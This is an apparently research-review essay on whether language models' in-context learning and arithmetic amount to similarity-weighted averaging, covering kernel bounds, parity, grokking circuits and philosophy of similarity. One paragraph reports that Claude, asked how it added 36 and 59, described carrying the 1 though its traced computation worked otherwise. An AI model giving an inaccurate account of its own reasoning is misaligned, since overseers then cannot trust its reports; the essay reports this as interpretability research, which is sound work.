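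Hu and colleagues ran a version of the test on examples in the prompt and got a result similar to that of the first GPT-2 experiment. They gave GPT-3.5 ten base-9 sums with worked steps, five random and five almost identical to the query. In all 14 cases they tested, removing similar sums hurt performance more than removing random ones. However, they had selected queries on which the examples helped a lot. The similar sums also shared most of their steps with the query, so the model could have been reusing those steps without comparing whole sums.

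### Does failure in a gap mean the model has no rule?

Training data never fully determines a rule. "Add the numbers" and "add the numbers unless both are between 40 and 60" fit GPT-2's training data equally well, and a network will learn whichever is easier to represent. The experiment by Dong and colleagues supports this explanation, because two networks fine-tuned on the same sums generalised differently to the sums missing from training.

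A model can also learn the wrong general rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares models that solve each subproblem separately with models that have access to all their earlier reasoning. That access can make a wrong rule easier to describe than the intended one, and the difference between the two rules appears only on problems outside the training range.

Modular addition is a good test case because researchers know an algorithm that small transformers learn for it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that the network represents numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This matches the remainder when 9 + 5 = 14 is divided by 12.

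The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, at several frequencies ω. According to the summary in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), it combines them with identities such as

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb.

It then scores each possible answer c by cos ω(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With 113 possible answers and the lowest frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies makes the gap much larger.

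Such networks show grokking, meaning they start to generalise long after memorising their training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding angles forms gradually in the meantime and the memorised answers disappear afterwards. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer learns modular multiplication by turning it into addition of exponents. For example, when divided by 7, 3² leaves remainder 2 and 3³ leaves remainder 6, so 2 × 6 leaves the same remainder as 3²⁺³ = 3⁵, which is 5.

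An algorithm like this needs one position for each number and no stored answers, so it should also work for pairs left out of training. But when Hu and colleagues trained five small transformers on modular addition with 59 numbers and left out a square containing 8% of the pairs, the models got some of those pairs wrong. Training on a random 80% of the pairs had been enough for perfect accuracy. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses a random 30% to produce delayed generalisation on a similar task. The location of the missing pairs evidently matters as well as their number.

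The five networks can't have been computing the exact formula inside the holes. The gap in the training data may have led them to learn another method, or a faulty version of the formula. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier evidence that training settings can change which mechanism a network learns. Hu and colleagues did not trace the networks' circuits, so it is unclear which they learned.

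### The parts that add in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the parts of four pretrained language models, including two versions of Llama 3, that do arithmetic. Like Gao and Gao, they swapped internal values between runs to see which parts affected the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic performance.

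Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180 in subtraction problems, and others respond when the first number is even. The problem 226 − 68 fits several such patterns, and each matching neuron adds a little to the score of 158.

Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy fell much further when neurons for several of a problem's patterns were disabled at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorising answers and running an algorithm. The neuron for answers from 150 to 180 applies to about 26,000 subtractions of numbers up to 1,000, so it is hardly a stored case in the usual sense. But it can't produce an answer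 alone, and the models still made mistakes when the combined support for the right answer was too weak. These models process a number such as 226 as a single token, and models that process each digit separately may work differently.

Anthropic researchers found a similar division of labour in 2025 when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is near 92. Another stores the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

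The component for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped Claude predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a list of references, it helped Claude work out the year of a journal's 36th volume. When the researchers replaced it with the component for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Claude has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but can use this fact wherever it adds numbers ending in 6 and 9.

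Language models may also use angles to add. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that they represent numbers on a helix and add them with a form of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism. The two accounts can be compatible, since a circle that repeats every ten numbers gives the last digit and position along the helix gives the approximate size.

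### Reusing parts of earlier computations

The same question applies to calculations with many steps. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. They drew each solution as a graph linking each intermediate result to the earlier ones it depends on. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even after far longer training.

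Dziri and colleagues counted how often each intermediate result in a model's written solution appeared in the training data together with all the steps leading to it. These partial computations were more frequent in the training data when the model's final answer was right. The researchers conclude that the models match parts of computations in the training data, which is consistent with GPT-2's failure on 47 + 48.

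The evidence is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and rare partial computations may be harder. The model also didn't always reach its answer through the steps it wrote. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size it had not been trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers came with at least one mistake in the steps.

Failure on larger problems is even weaker evidence. A model that follows the right rule but makes a mistake in 1% of steps will complete a 100-step calculation without error only 37% of the time. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right in this study, and some now produce proofs of famous open problems.

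### How small are the stored cases?

Hu and colleagues' definition of rule-based reasoning depends on how many unit rules a training set can reasonably cover, which is a matter of degree. Two-digit sums are also finite in number, and a large training set could contain all of them. Case-based and rule-based reasoning are therefore better understood as the ends of a scale, and a model's place on it depends on how small its stored cases are and how many problems they apply to.

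| What the model stores | Example | Number needed to add numbers up to 99 | What a test would have to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sums | 47 + 48 = 95 | 10,000 | The sum and its neighbours |
| Digit sums with a carry | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 200 | Every sum that uses the step |
| Last-digit facts | 6 and 9 give 5 | 100, plus a way to estimate size | Every sum of numbers with those last digits |
| A position for each number | 9 is at 270° on a 12-hour clock | 100, plus a way to combine positions | Every sum that contains the number |

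Sums of 12-digit numbers use the same 200 digit steps as sums of two-digit numbers, each adding two digits and a carry, which is why these small cases generalise so much further than whole sums. Testing whether a model relies on them also requires a different deletion test. An experimenter could remove every example of one step, such as 4 + 4 + 1, while keeping as many nearby sums as possible, and in a separate run remove nearby sums while keeping the step. Comparing the two runs would show whether the model depends on digit steps or on nearby sums.

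As the stored cases get smaller, they explain less of the model's success. A model that has memorised 47 + 48 = 95 can recall the whole answer, but one that has memorised only column sums such as 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 must also keep track of the carry, apply each sum in the right column and put the digits together in order.

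## Which functions are hard for kernel methods, and what do depth and step-by-step reasoning add?

A model that adds by recalling column sums makes many small predictions in order instead of one large one. This matters because, for some functions with a one-line definition, a single weighted average over stored examples provably needs more examples than anyone could store.

### Why neighbours run out

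Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1 and the stored examples fill the range evenly. With one input, about one example in five lies within 0.1 of the query. With ten inputs, only about one in ten million is that close on all ten.

A wider bandwidth takes in more examples but increases the bias. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, give the usual formula for the expected error of kernel regression, leaving out the noise in the query's own output:

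C₁/(nhᵈ) + C₂h⁴,

where n is the number of examples, d the number of inputs, h the bandwidth, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the variance and the second the squared bias. With ten inputs, halving h divides the bias term by 16 but multiplies the variance term by 1,024.

Even with the best bandwidth, the error falls only in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of inputs. If 100 examples are enough with one input, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 with six inputs, a million with 11 and ten billion with 21. Statisticians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

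The curse of dimensionality is milder when the data vary in fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. Photographs of a turning cup contain millions of pixel values, but they all lie along a single curve because only the angle changes. Bengio and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour predictor uses only distances between close neighbours, so the severity of the curse depends on the dimension of the curve or surface that holds the data. A language model's feature space can therefore have thousands of dimensions and still contain useful neighbours, provided that the texts occupy a low-dimensional part of it.

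### Functions that change too often

Low dimension doesn't help if the function changes rapidly. Bengio and colleagues use a theorem that a weighted sum of k Gaussian kernels with the same bandwidth crosses zero at most 2k times along a straight line, even if some of the weights are negative. A sine wave with 1,000 full cycles crosses zero about 2,000 times, so a Gaussian kernel method needs at least 1,000 examples to get the wave's sign right everywhere.

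Bengio and colleagues argue that functions such as the sine wave are hard only for learners whose sole assumption is that nearby inputs have similar outputs. A learner that prefers short programs could identify the sine wave from a few points, because "sin(x)" is only six characters long.

Parity is a more extreme case. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Changing any bit changes the parity, so all the nearest neighbours of a string have the wrong label. Suppose the store holds every three-bit string except the query, and each mismatch halves the similarity. The right label gets a total weight of 0.75 and the wrong one gets 1.625. The wrong label also wins with any other number of bits and any bandwidth, so a Gaussian kernel average over all the strings but one always mislabels the missing string.

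Negative weights can fix this, but only with a huge number of stored examples. Bengio and colleagues prove that a sum of Gaussians of one width, centred on bit strings, needs at least 2^(d−1) terms to compute the parity of d bits, which is 524,288 terms for 20 bits. The number is this large because the centres must be examples. If they can be anywhere, d + 1 Gaussians are enough, for example when placed along the diagonal of the cube, where a centre's distance to a string depends only on how many ones the string contains.

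### A bound for every fixed kernel

In *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, Hsu (2025) gives a short argument that parity is hard for any kernel chosen in advance, not just the Gaussian.

A prediction from n stored examples is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each example. The labels can change the weights in this sum but not the functions. There are 2ᵈ parity functions on d bits, one for each set of bits that might count, and no two of them are correlated over the full list of strings. Sums of n functions can capture at most n uncorrelated functions' worth of variation in total. To keep the average squared error at ε or below on every parity, the method must capture a share 1 − ε of each, so

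n ≥ (1 − ε)2ᵈ.

For 20 bits and ε = 0.1, it needs about 944,000 examples, or 90% of all possible strings. The argument applies to every linear smoother, including kernel regression and ridge regression.

If the parity depends on only k of the d bits, the bound falls to (1 − ε) times the number of ways to choose k bits from d. There are 1,140 ways to choose three bits from 20, so with 140 demonstrations of such a parity, no linear smoother can have an average squared error below about 0.88, where always answering zero scores 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers did no better than guessing on that task, but no fixed kernel could do it well either.

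The bound concerns performance across all the parity functions, so it doesn't apply to a kernel built for one known parity. If K(x, x′) is the parity of x times the parity of x′, a single example is enough to learn that parity. The bound also assumes that the labels don't influence the kernel. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) gives a bound for a single parity, but only for kernels that treat all directions alike. Kernel ridge regression with such a kernel needs at least 2^(d−1)(1 − √ε) examples to learn the parity of all d bits. This result applies to a very wide, fully connected network whose features stay fixed during training.

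Other methods need far less data. Each noiseless example of an unknown parity gives one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that an algorithm can solve these equations quickly, using only 20 independent ones for 20 bits. Hsu notes that efficient methods exist even for noisy labels if the learner can choose its inputs in advance, but that kernel methods gain nothing from this choice.

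The bound doesn't apply to networks that change their features, but they may still fail to learn parity. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a second limit, on algorithms that use only averages over the data. To learn parity, these algorithms need exponentially many averages or exponentially precise ones. Gradient descent on large batches also uses averages, so it can fail on parity for a reason unrelated to kernels.

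Networks have a clearer advantage on functions built in layers, where each layer combines the results of the one below. In *Backward Feature Correction*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) prove that deep networks can learn a class of such functions from a number of examples that grows as a power of d. Any kernel method needs a number that grows faster than every power of d, even to be slightly accurate.

### Kernel machines that change their features

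Kernel methods can also be given a way to learn features. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that networks learn by giving more weight to features that influence their predictions, and built a kernel method that does the same. Their recursive feature machine uses a kernel such as

K(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)/L),

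where L sets the bandwidth and the matrix M sets how much a difference in each direction counts. At first, M treats all directions alike. The machine fits a kernel predictor f to the data, then computes the average gradient outer product,

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the prediction at xᵢ changes with each input. It replaces M with a power of G, usually the square root, and fits again.

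Suppose there are two inputs and the first fit is f(x) = 3x₁. Its gradient is (3, 0) everywhere, so G has a 9 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the new M has a 3 in place of the 9. Differences in the second input no longer affect similarity, so the next fit has only one dimension to cover. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that this can work even when the first fit is poor. If a function depends on only a few directions, a first fit that captures mainly its simplest part can already reveal all of those directions.

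Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) tried the method on modular arithmetic, including addition modulo 61, in *Emergence in non-neural models*. They coded each number as a list of 61 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 marking the number's place, so the inputs contained no information about which numbers were close. The machine fitted its training sums perfectly from the first round, but for about eight rounds it got almost none of the other sums right. A few rounds later it got all of them right.

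This is the grokking that small networks show on the same task, but here it happened without a network or gradient descent. Neither the training error, which was always zero, nor the early test error signalled the change. Meanwhile, M had been changing steadily. Its entries linking a first number to a second came to depend only on the sum or difference of the two numbers modulo 61.

To test whether this pattern was responsible, Mallinar and colleagues built it into the inputs, using numbers that were otherwise random. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine then learned addition without updating its features, and did better than the machine that had to learn its features. The same change helped networks trained on 17.5% of the sums. They reached perfect accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks with the original inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

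They also prove that a kernel machine with features of this type can add numbers as angles, the algorithm that earlier work had found in networks. In the proof, the machine gets every sum and a separate M for each possible answer, so the proof doesn't fully explain the experiment, where the machine saw only some of the sums. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs Bernal and colleagues, 2026) later indicated that the choice of missing sums also matters, as it did for Hu and colleagues' networks.

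So a kernel machine can learn a rule that holds for sums outside its training data. This doesn't contradict Hsu's bound, because the kernel depends on the labels through M. For the same reason, the procedure as a whole isn't a linear smoother over its training data, although each round is. Each round also uses kernel regression without a ridge penalty, which allows negative weights, so the result doesn't support plain averaging.

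### What many steps can do

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that depth can also overcome the limits of a single average, because each layer applies a non-linear step after averaging. Without that step, an average of averages would still lie between the smallest and largest of the original values.

Take the parity of two bits, this time written as 1 for odd and 0 for even. A head that attends equally to both bits computes their mean m, which is 0, ½ or 1. The feed-forward block can then compute

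2m − 4 max(0, m − ½),

which gives 0, 1 and 0, the correct answers. For 20 bits, the mean has 21 possible values, and a zigzag function with 19 bends gives the right answer for each. A sum of Gaussians centred on examples needed more than half a million terms for this. The head here averages the bits of the query itself, not the labels of stored examples, which is also what most attention in a language model does.

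A model can also work through the string one bit at a time and write down the parity so far. Each step then needs only four stored cases:

| Parity so far | Next bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

A nearest-neighbour lookup in this table always finds an exact match. Repeating the lookup 20 times gives the parity of 20 bits, and the same four cases work for a string of any length. Each step is a nearest-neighbour prediction, but together they compute a function on which nearest-neighbour prediction over complete strings fails. Wu and Cao's majority vote among neighbours works on the same principle.

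A language model gains this ability by generating text, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers can simulate any finite automaton if the number of intermediate steps grows in proportion to the input length. A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one by one and keeps track of a limited number of states, as the parity table does. Without intermediate steps, transformers can't simulate all such machines unless TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of problems in complexity theory, are the same.

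A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can run any algorithm. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can simulate t steps of one by generating roughly t tokens, plus a number proportional to the length of the input. Each token records what the machine has just written, how it moved and its new state. On the next pass, the transformer retrieves the symbol at the machine's current position and works out the next move. The required vector length grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps.

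The fact that each attention head averages therefore doesn't imply that the whole language model can only average. These theorems show what a model could do with some choice of weights, but training may not find those weights. The transformers that failed to learn parity from examples, for instance, had an architecture that can represent it.

### What the recent proofs count against

Language models have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof and a formal version in Lean. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified all 17 million lines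 of it within a day, using several independent proof checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

A single average over the answers to similar-looking problems can't explain this. There was no published proof to copy, and blending proofs of related theorems doesn't give an approximate proof of a new one, since Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step.

The fluid-motion result is a less clear example than the others because the model may have been trained on related drafts. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge and had put drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions.

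However, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October, and copying is unlikely to explain so many. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts only 78 counterexamples among them and describes most as general proofs. It estimates very roughly that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens.

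Each of those tokens was a separate prediction, so the proofs are not evidence against an account in which similarity guides each of a million steps. They are also not evidence about how a model labels a film review from three demonstrations, since it may produce that answer in a single pass.

If defenders of the many-step account specify which steps count as similar, it predicts that success will depend much more on whether the individual steps are familiar than on whether the whole problem is. GPT-2's failure on 47 + 48, which needed an unfamiliar column sum, fits this prediction. Nobody has yet listed the steps a model would need to have seen to write a proof.

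## If the similarity is learned, is the explanation still deflationary?

Anyone who attributes a long proof to similarity at every step still has to say what makes one step similar to another. If a model learns that measure in training, much of its competence may lie in the measure. This matters for the deflationary argument, which runs as follows:

1. A language model's outputs are similarity-weighted averages of stored examples.
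2. Computing such an average requires no understanding.
3. So the model's competence requires no understanding.

Whether the outputs are such averages depends on the task. If any weighted sum counts, the claim holds for every network trained by gradient descent, so it is not specific to language models.

The claim that averaging requires no understanding looks safer, because a spreadsheet can multiply labels by weights and add up the results. But the conclusion follows only if producing the weights also requires no understanding.

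### A kernel that contains the answer

Let f be any function, let the stored outputs be yᵢ = f(xᵢ), and choose the kernel K(x, x′) = f(x) f(x′). Then

Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ) = f(x) Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)² = f(x).

This weighted sum gives the right output for every query, even with a single stored example, as long as that example's output isn't zero. Suppose f is 1 for true mathematical statements and −1 for false ones. If the only stored example were "2 + 2 = 4", labelled 1, the sum would still correctly label every statement, including unsolved conjectures. But computing the similarity score requires the value of f at the query, which means already knowing whether the statement is true.

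This denominator differs from the Nadaraya-Watson one, which would cancel f(x) and give every query the same answer. A true weighted average can also reproduce f, using a kernel under which two inputs are similar only when their correct answers match.

In the three-point example, where f(x) = 10x, the product kernel is 100xx′, which is the ordinary dot product times a constant that cancels. Yet linear regression with a dot product isn't cheating, because the same kernel would learn a slope of 7 or 13 from different labels. The kernel assumes that outputs are proportional to inputs, but the slope comes from the labels. With the kernel for mathematical truth, new labels could only rescale or reverse the same set of answers. We can therefore judge how much of the answer a kernel contains by changing the labels and seeing how many functions it can learn.

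### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, argued that calling two things similar is almost uninformative until we specify how they are similar. At an airport, a pilot compares bags by weight, while a passenger cares about owner and destination, so they may disagree about which bags are most alike. Counting shared properties can't settle the disagreement, because if every set of things counts as a property, any two things in a universe of ten share exactly 256 properties. To rank pairs by similarity, we have to decide which properties matter.

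Goodman applied this to prediction. If some measurements lie on a straight line, a new point on that line resembles them in that respect, but a point anywhere else also resembles them, because some curve passes through it and all the others. Goodman suspected that our habits of prediction determine what we count as similar, rather than the reverse. On this view, "the model predicts from similar cases" explains very little until someone states the kernel.

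Stating the kernel specifies the respects in which two inputs are similar, but Goodman thought that once the respects are specified, mentioning similarity is often redundant. "These two things are similar in being red" just means that both are red. Gao and Gao's circuit may be an example. If only a demonstration's class affects the answer, "similar" just means "of the same class", and we can describe the circuit without mentioning similarity.

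A kernel that combines many features by degree doesn't reduce to one shared property. Goodman's objection to such combinations was that the weights change with the circumstances. Most people would say that two glasses of clear liquid are more like each other than like a glass of red liquid. But if one clear liquid is water, the other is acid and the red one is dyed water, a thirsty person would group the red glass with the water. In a language model, the rest of the prompt can change the weights in a similar way, and explaining how is a large part of explaining the model's competence.

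### Are rules and similarity different?

Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, consider whether reasoning by similarity and following rules are distinct at all. Given any rule, we can define the distance between two inputs as 0 if the rule gives them the same output and 1 if it doesn't. Following the rule then looks like reasoning by similarity. Conversely, a procedure for computing similarity is a kind of rule.

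Hahn and Chater reject this rule-based distance as a measure of similarity. They require similarity to depend on shared properties, to come in degrees and to be highest for identical things. The rule-based distance has only two values and treats any two inputs with the same output as identical.

Their own distinction concerns how a system matches a new case with what it has stored. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" has a condition that is more abstract than the new case, and the case either meets it or doesn't. Reasoning by similarity compares the new case with stored cases described in equal detail, and the match can be partial. Both require something stored to match against, so the fact that similar rocks make similar splashes doesn't mean that the water is reasoning by similarity.

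By this standard, an ordinary network trained by backpropagation uses neither rules nor similarity, because it keeps no past inputs to compare with new ones. The same seems true of a language model and its training data. But the model can still use attention to match a query with the demonstrations in a prompt, so the deflationary argument is most plausible for prompts.

But suppose again that only class matters in Gao and Gao's circuit. The match is then all-or-nothing, between two equally abstract descriptions. Hahn and Chater use the term "memory bank" for a system that can make only this kind of match, and such a system can't generalise. The circuit handles new sentences, so the generalising must happen earlier, in the layers that assign each sentence a class.

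Hahn and Chater also give a practical reason to doubt that similarity can be taken for granted. Irrelevant features cause the curse of dimensionality, which is why sophisticated programs that reasoned from past cases relied on extensive background knowledge to select and weight features.

Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, criticised another account for defining rule-based or similarity-based processing by one of its consequences. Hu and colleagues' definition of case-based reasoning is open to the same criticism, because it is based only on behaviour.

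### Similarity as something to measure

Goodman conceded that laboratory experiments can establish a standard measure of similarity for the conditions they use. Roger Shepard did this by using data on how people and animals generalise between stimuli, such as colours or tones, to place the stimuli in a space. In 1987 he proposed a universal law that generalisation from one stimulus to another falls exponentially with the distance between them in that space.

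*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) explains why the decline should be exponential. Suppose a mushroom makes someone ill. Poisonous mushrooms of its kind occupy some region of the space, but nobody knows the region's size or position. If the region is an interval of length 10, placed at random around the first mushroom, it has an 80% chance of including a mushroom 2 units away. Averaging over all possible lengths gives an exactly exponential decline if the lengths follow the distribution that assumes the least, and a nearly exponential one under other reasonable distributions. Under the first distribution, if the average length is 5, a mushroom 5 units away has a 37% chance of being in the region.

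The weights here are those an ideal reasoner would infer from one example, given that things come in kinds. If a second mushroom, 10 units from the first, belongs to the same region, any interval that contains both also contains everything between them. A mushroom halfway between them is therefore certain to be poisonous, so the reasoner appears to follow a rule. In 1999 Tenenbaum argued that abstracting rules and comparing examples are both special cases of Bayesian inference, which also explains how learners measure similarity.

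A deflationist can answer that a system may, without reasoning, use the weights an ideal reasoner would choose. Shepard and Kannappan's network produced the exponential decline with 20 input units and a simple learning rule. It could also learn a new measure of similarity. They trained it on ten responses in turn, each to the same five stimuli, then taught it another response from a single example. The new response fell off more steeply at the boundary of the group of five. They think natural selection did more than learning to shape the similarity space in animals.

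Later evidence supports Shepard's law but does not show that one measure of similarity fits every task. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) found that the law holds for natural images but that the correlation between judged similarity and generalisation varied considerably between domains. However, Nosofsky (1988) reported that a Gaussian decline described identification and categorisation data, contrary to the law.

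### What the deflationist can still say

A learned kernel still restricts how the stored answers combine. The range test applies to any kernel with non-negative weights, however much training went into it, and the label test applies as long as the labels don't affect the weights.

If the similarity is learned, the averaging account still predicts that accuracy will fall as queries get further from every example in feature space. Researchers can test this if they measure the distances before they look at the errors.

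Moving the question to the features is progress because researchers can read a model's internal vectors, alter them and measure what changes, which they can't do with "understanding" in general. The process that creates the features may also be simple. Mallinar and colleagues' kernel machine learned modular addition by repeatedly giving more weight to the input directions that affected its predictions. Nothing in this procedure looks like understanding, so a deflationist can argue that both the averaging and the learning are mechanical.

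This is the deflationist's best reply, but it draws a conclusion about what a system learned from how it learned. Natural selection is also a mechanical process, and few people would conclude that the organisms it produced understand nothing. A simple learning process can produce a complicated measure of similarity, and the critic claims that such a measure explains most of the model's behaviour.

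### A model whose averaging is visible

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* introduces KernelICL, a model for tables of data that lets us examine how it represents rows separately from how it predicts their labels. It starts from TabICL, a transformer that reads labelled rows of a table and classifies new ones. TabICL's encoder turns each new row into a vector, and a small neural network turns that vector into an answer. KernelICL replaces the small network with a kernel, so each answer is a weighted average of the labels, and a user can inspect the weights. Its developers fine-tuned it on synthetic tables and tested it on 55 real datasets with two labels each.

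| Final step after the learned encoder | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 82.9% |
| Gaussian kernel average | 82.9% |
| Nearest neighbours, number chosen for each dataset | 82.8% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 81.3% |
| Equal weight on every row | about 70% |

So averaging can replace a neural network at the final step with almost no loss, but it needs the learned vectors. When the methods averaged over similar numbers of rows, nearest neighbours in the learned space were about five percentage points more accurate than nearest neighbours in the raw inputs.

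One of the datasets concerns diabetes. Predictions from five neighbours were right for 75.3% of 154 patients in the learned space and 68.8% with raw inputs, a difference of only ten patients. The choice of neighbours is more informative. Gaps between patients and their chosen neighbours are scaled so that the average across all eight measurements is 1. The gap in blood glucose fell from 1.21 with raw inputs to 0.59 in the learned space, while the gap in skin thickness rose from 0.71 to 1.18. The learned space therefore gave more weight to glucose, a main risk factor for diabetes.

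The fine-tuning tables were synthetic, so the encoder probably had to work out from the labelled patients which measurements mattered. It can do this because it reads the labels before the kernel averages them. In principle, it could predict each row's label and place rows with the same predicted label together. The final average would then only return an answer the encoder had already found, as with the kernel that contains f. The visible weights show which patients counted towards a prediction, but they can't rule this out.

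An experimenter could run the model twice with one patient's label changed. The first run would change the label only in the final average and keep all the vectors as they were. The second would also change it in the encoder's input. The difference between the two answers would show how much of the label's effect comes through the kernel.

### Judging by degree

How much an average explains depends partly on how the kernel is set. KernelICL's developers classify methods by what adapts to the dataset: nothing, only the bandwidth, the bandwidth and the vectors, or the bandwidth, the vectors and the form of the kernel. The deflationary explanation is strongest when nothing adapts, as when Turnbull and Simon used a kernel with fixed features to learn new linear tasks. It weakens as the data, especially the labels, do more to shape the kernel.

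The kernel's simplicity also matters, and the fair measure of it is the length of the shortest accurate description of what the kernel does. A Gaussian kernel on raw numbers takes one line to write down. An encoder may have billions of weights, but it can still compute a simple similarity. If researchers found that a model compares film reviews only by how favourable they are, its kernel would be simple. It would also contain most of the answer, so simplicity alone can't make an explanation deflationary.

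The table shows how much of a system's performance a fixed kernel recovers, using results for GPT-J (Han and colleagues), GPT-4o-mini (Narnoli and Surdeanu) and KernelICL. The last column gives the fixed kernel's improvement over the baseline as a share of the full system's improvement. The baseline is random guessing for text and equal weights for tabular data.

| Task and system | Baseline | Fixed kernel | Full system | Share recovered |
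|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| Film reviews, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 72% | 92% | 52% |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | 50% | 52% | 80.5% | 7% |
| 55 tables, KernelICL with five neighbours | about 70% | about 76% | 81% | roughly half |

For text, the fixed kernel came from a separate sentence encoder that had also learned from text, so it was fixed only in the sense that the model under test did not supply it. The choice of encoder can completely change the result, as it did for Liu and colleagues' votes among similar film reviews. A high share doesn't prove that the model averages.

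Transfer is the most revealing criterion, because a kernel made for one answer fails when the task changes. If the same similarity measure works for sentiment, topic and authorship with only the labels changed, it can't simply encode one task's answer, and the predictions must depend substantially on the labels. That strengthens the case that the model averages. But recognising which cases are alike, across many tasks, is also a large part of what people mean by understanding a subject. The deflationary conclusion therefore wouldn't follow even if a model with such a kernel answered every query by averaging.
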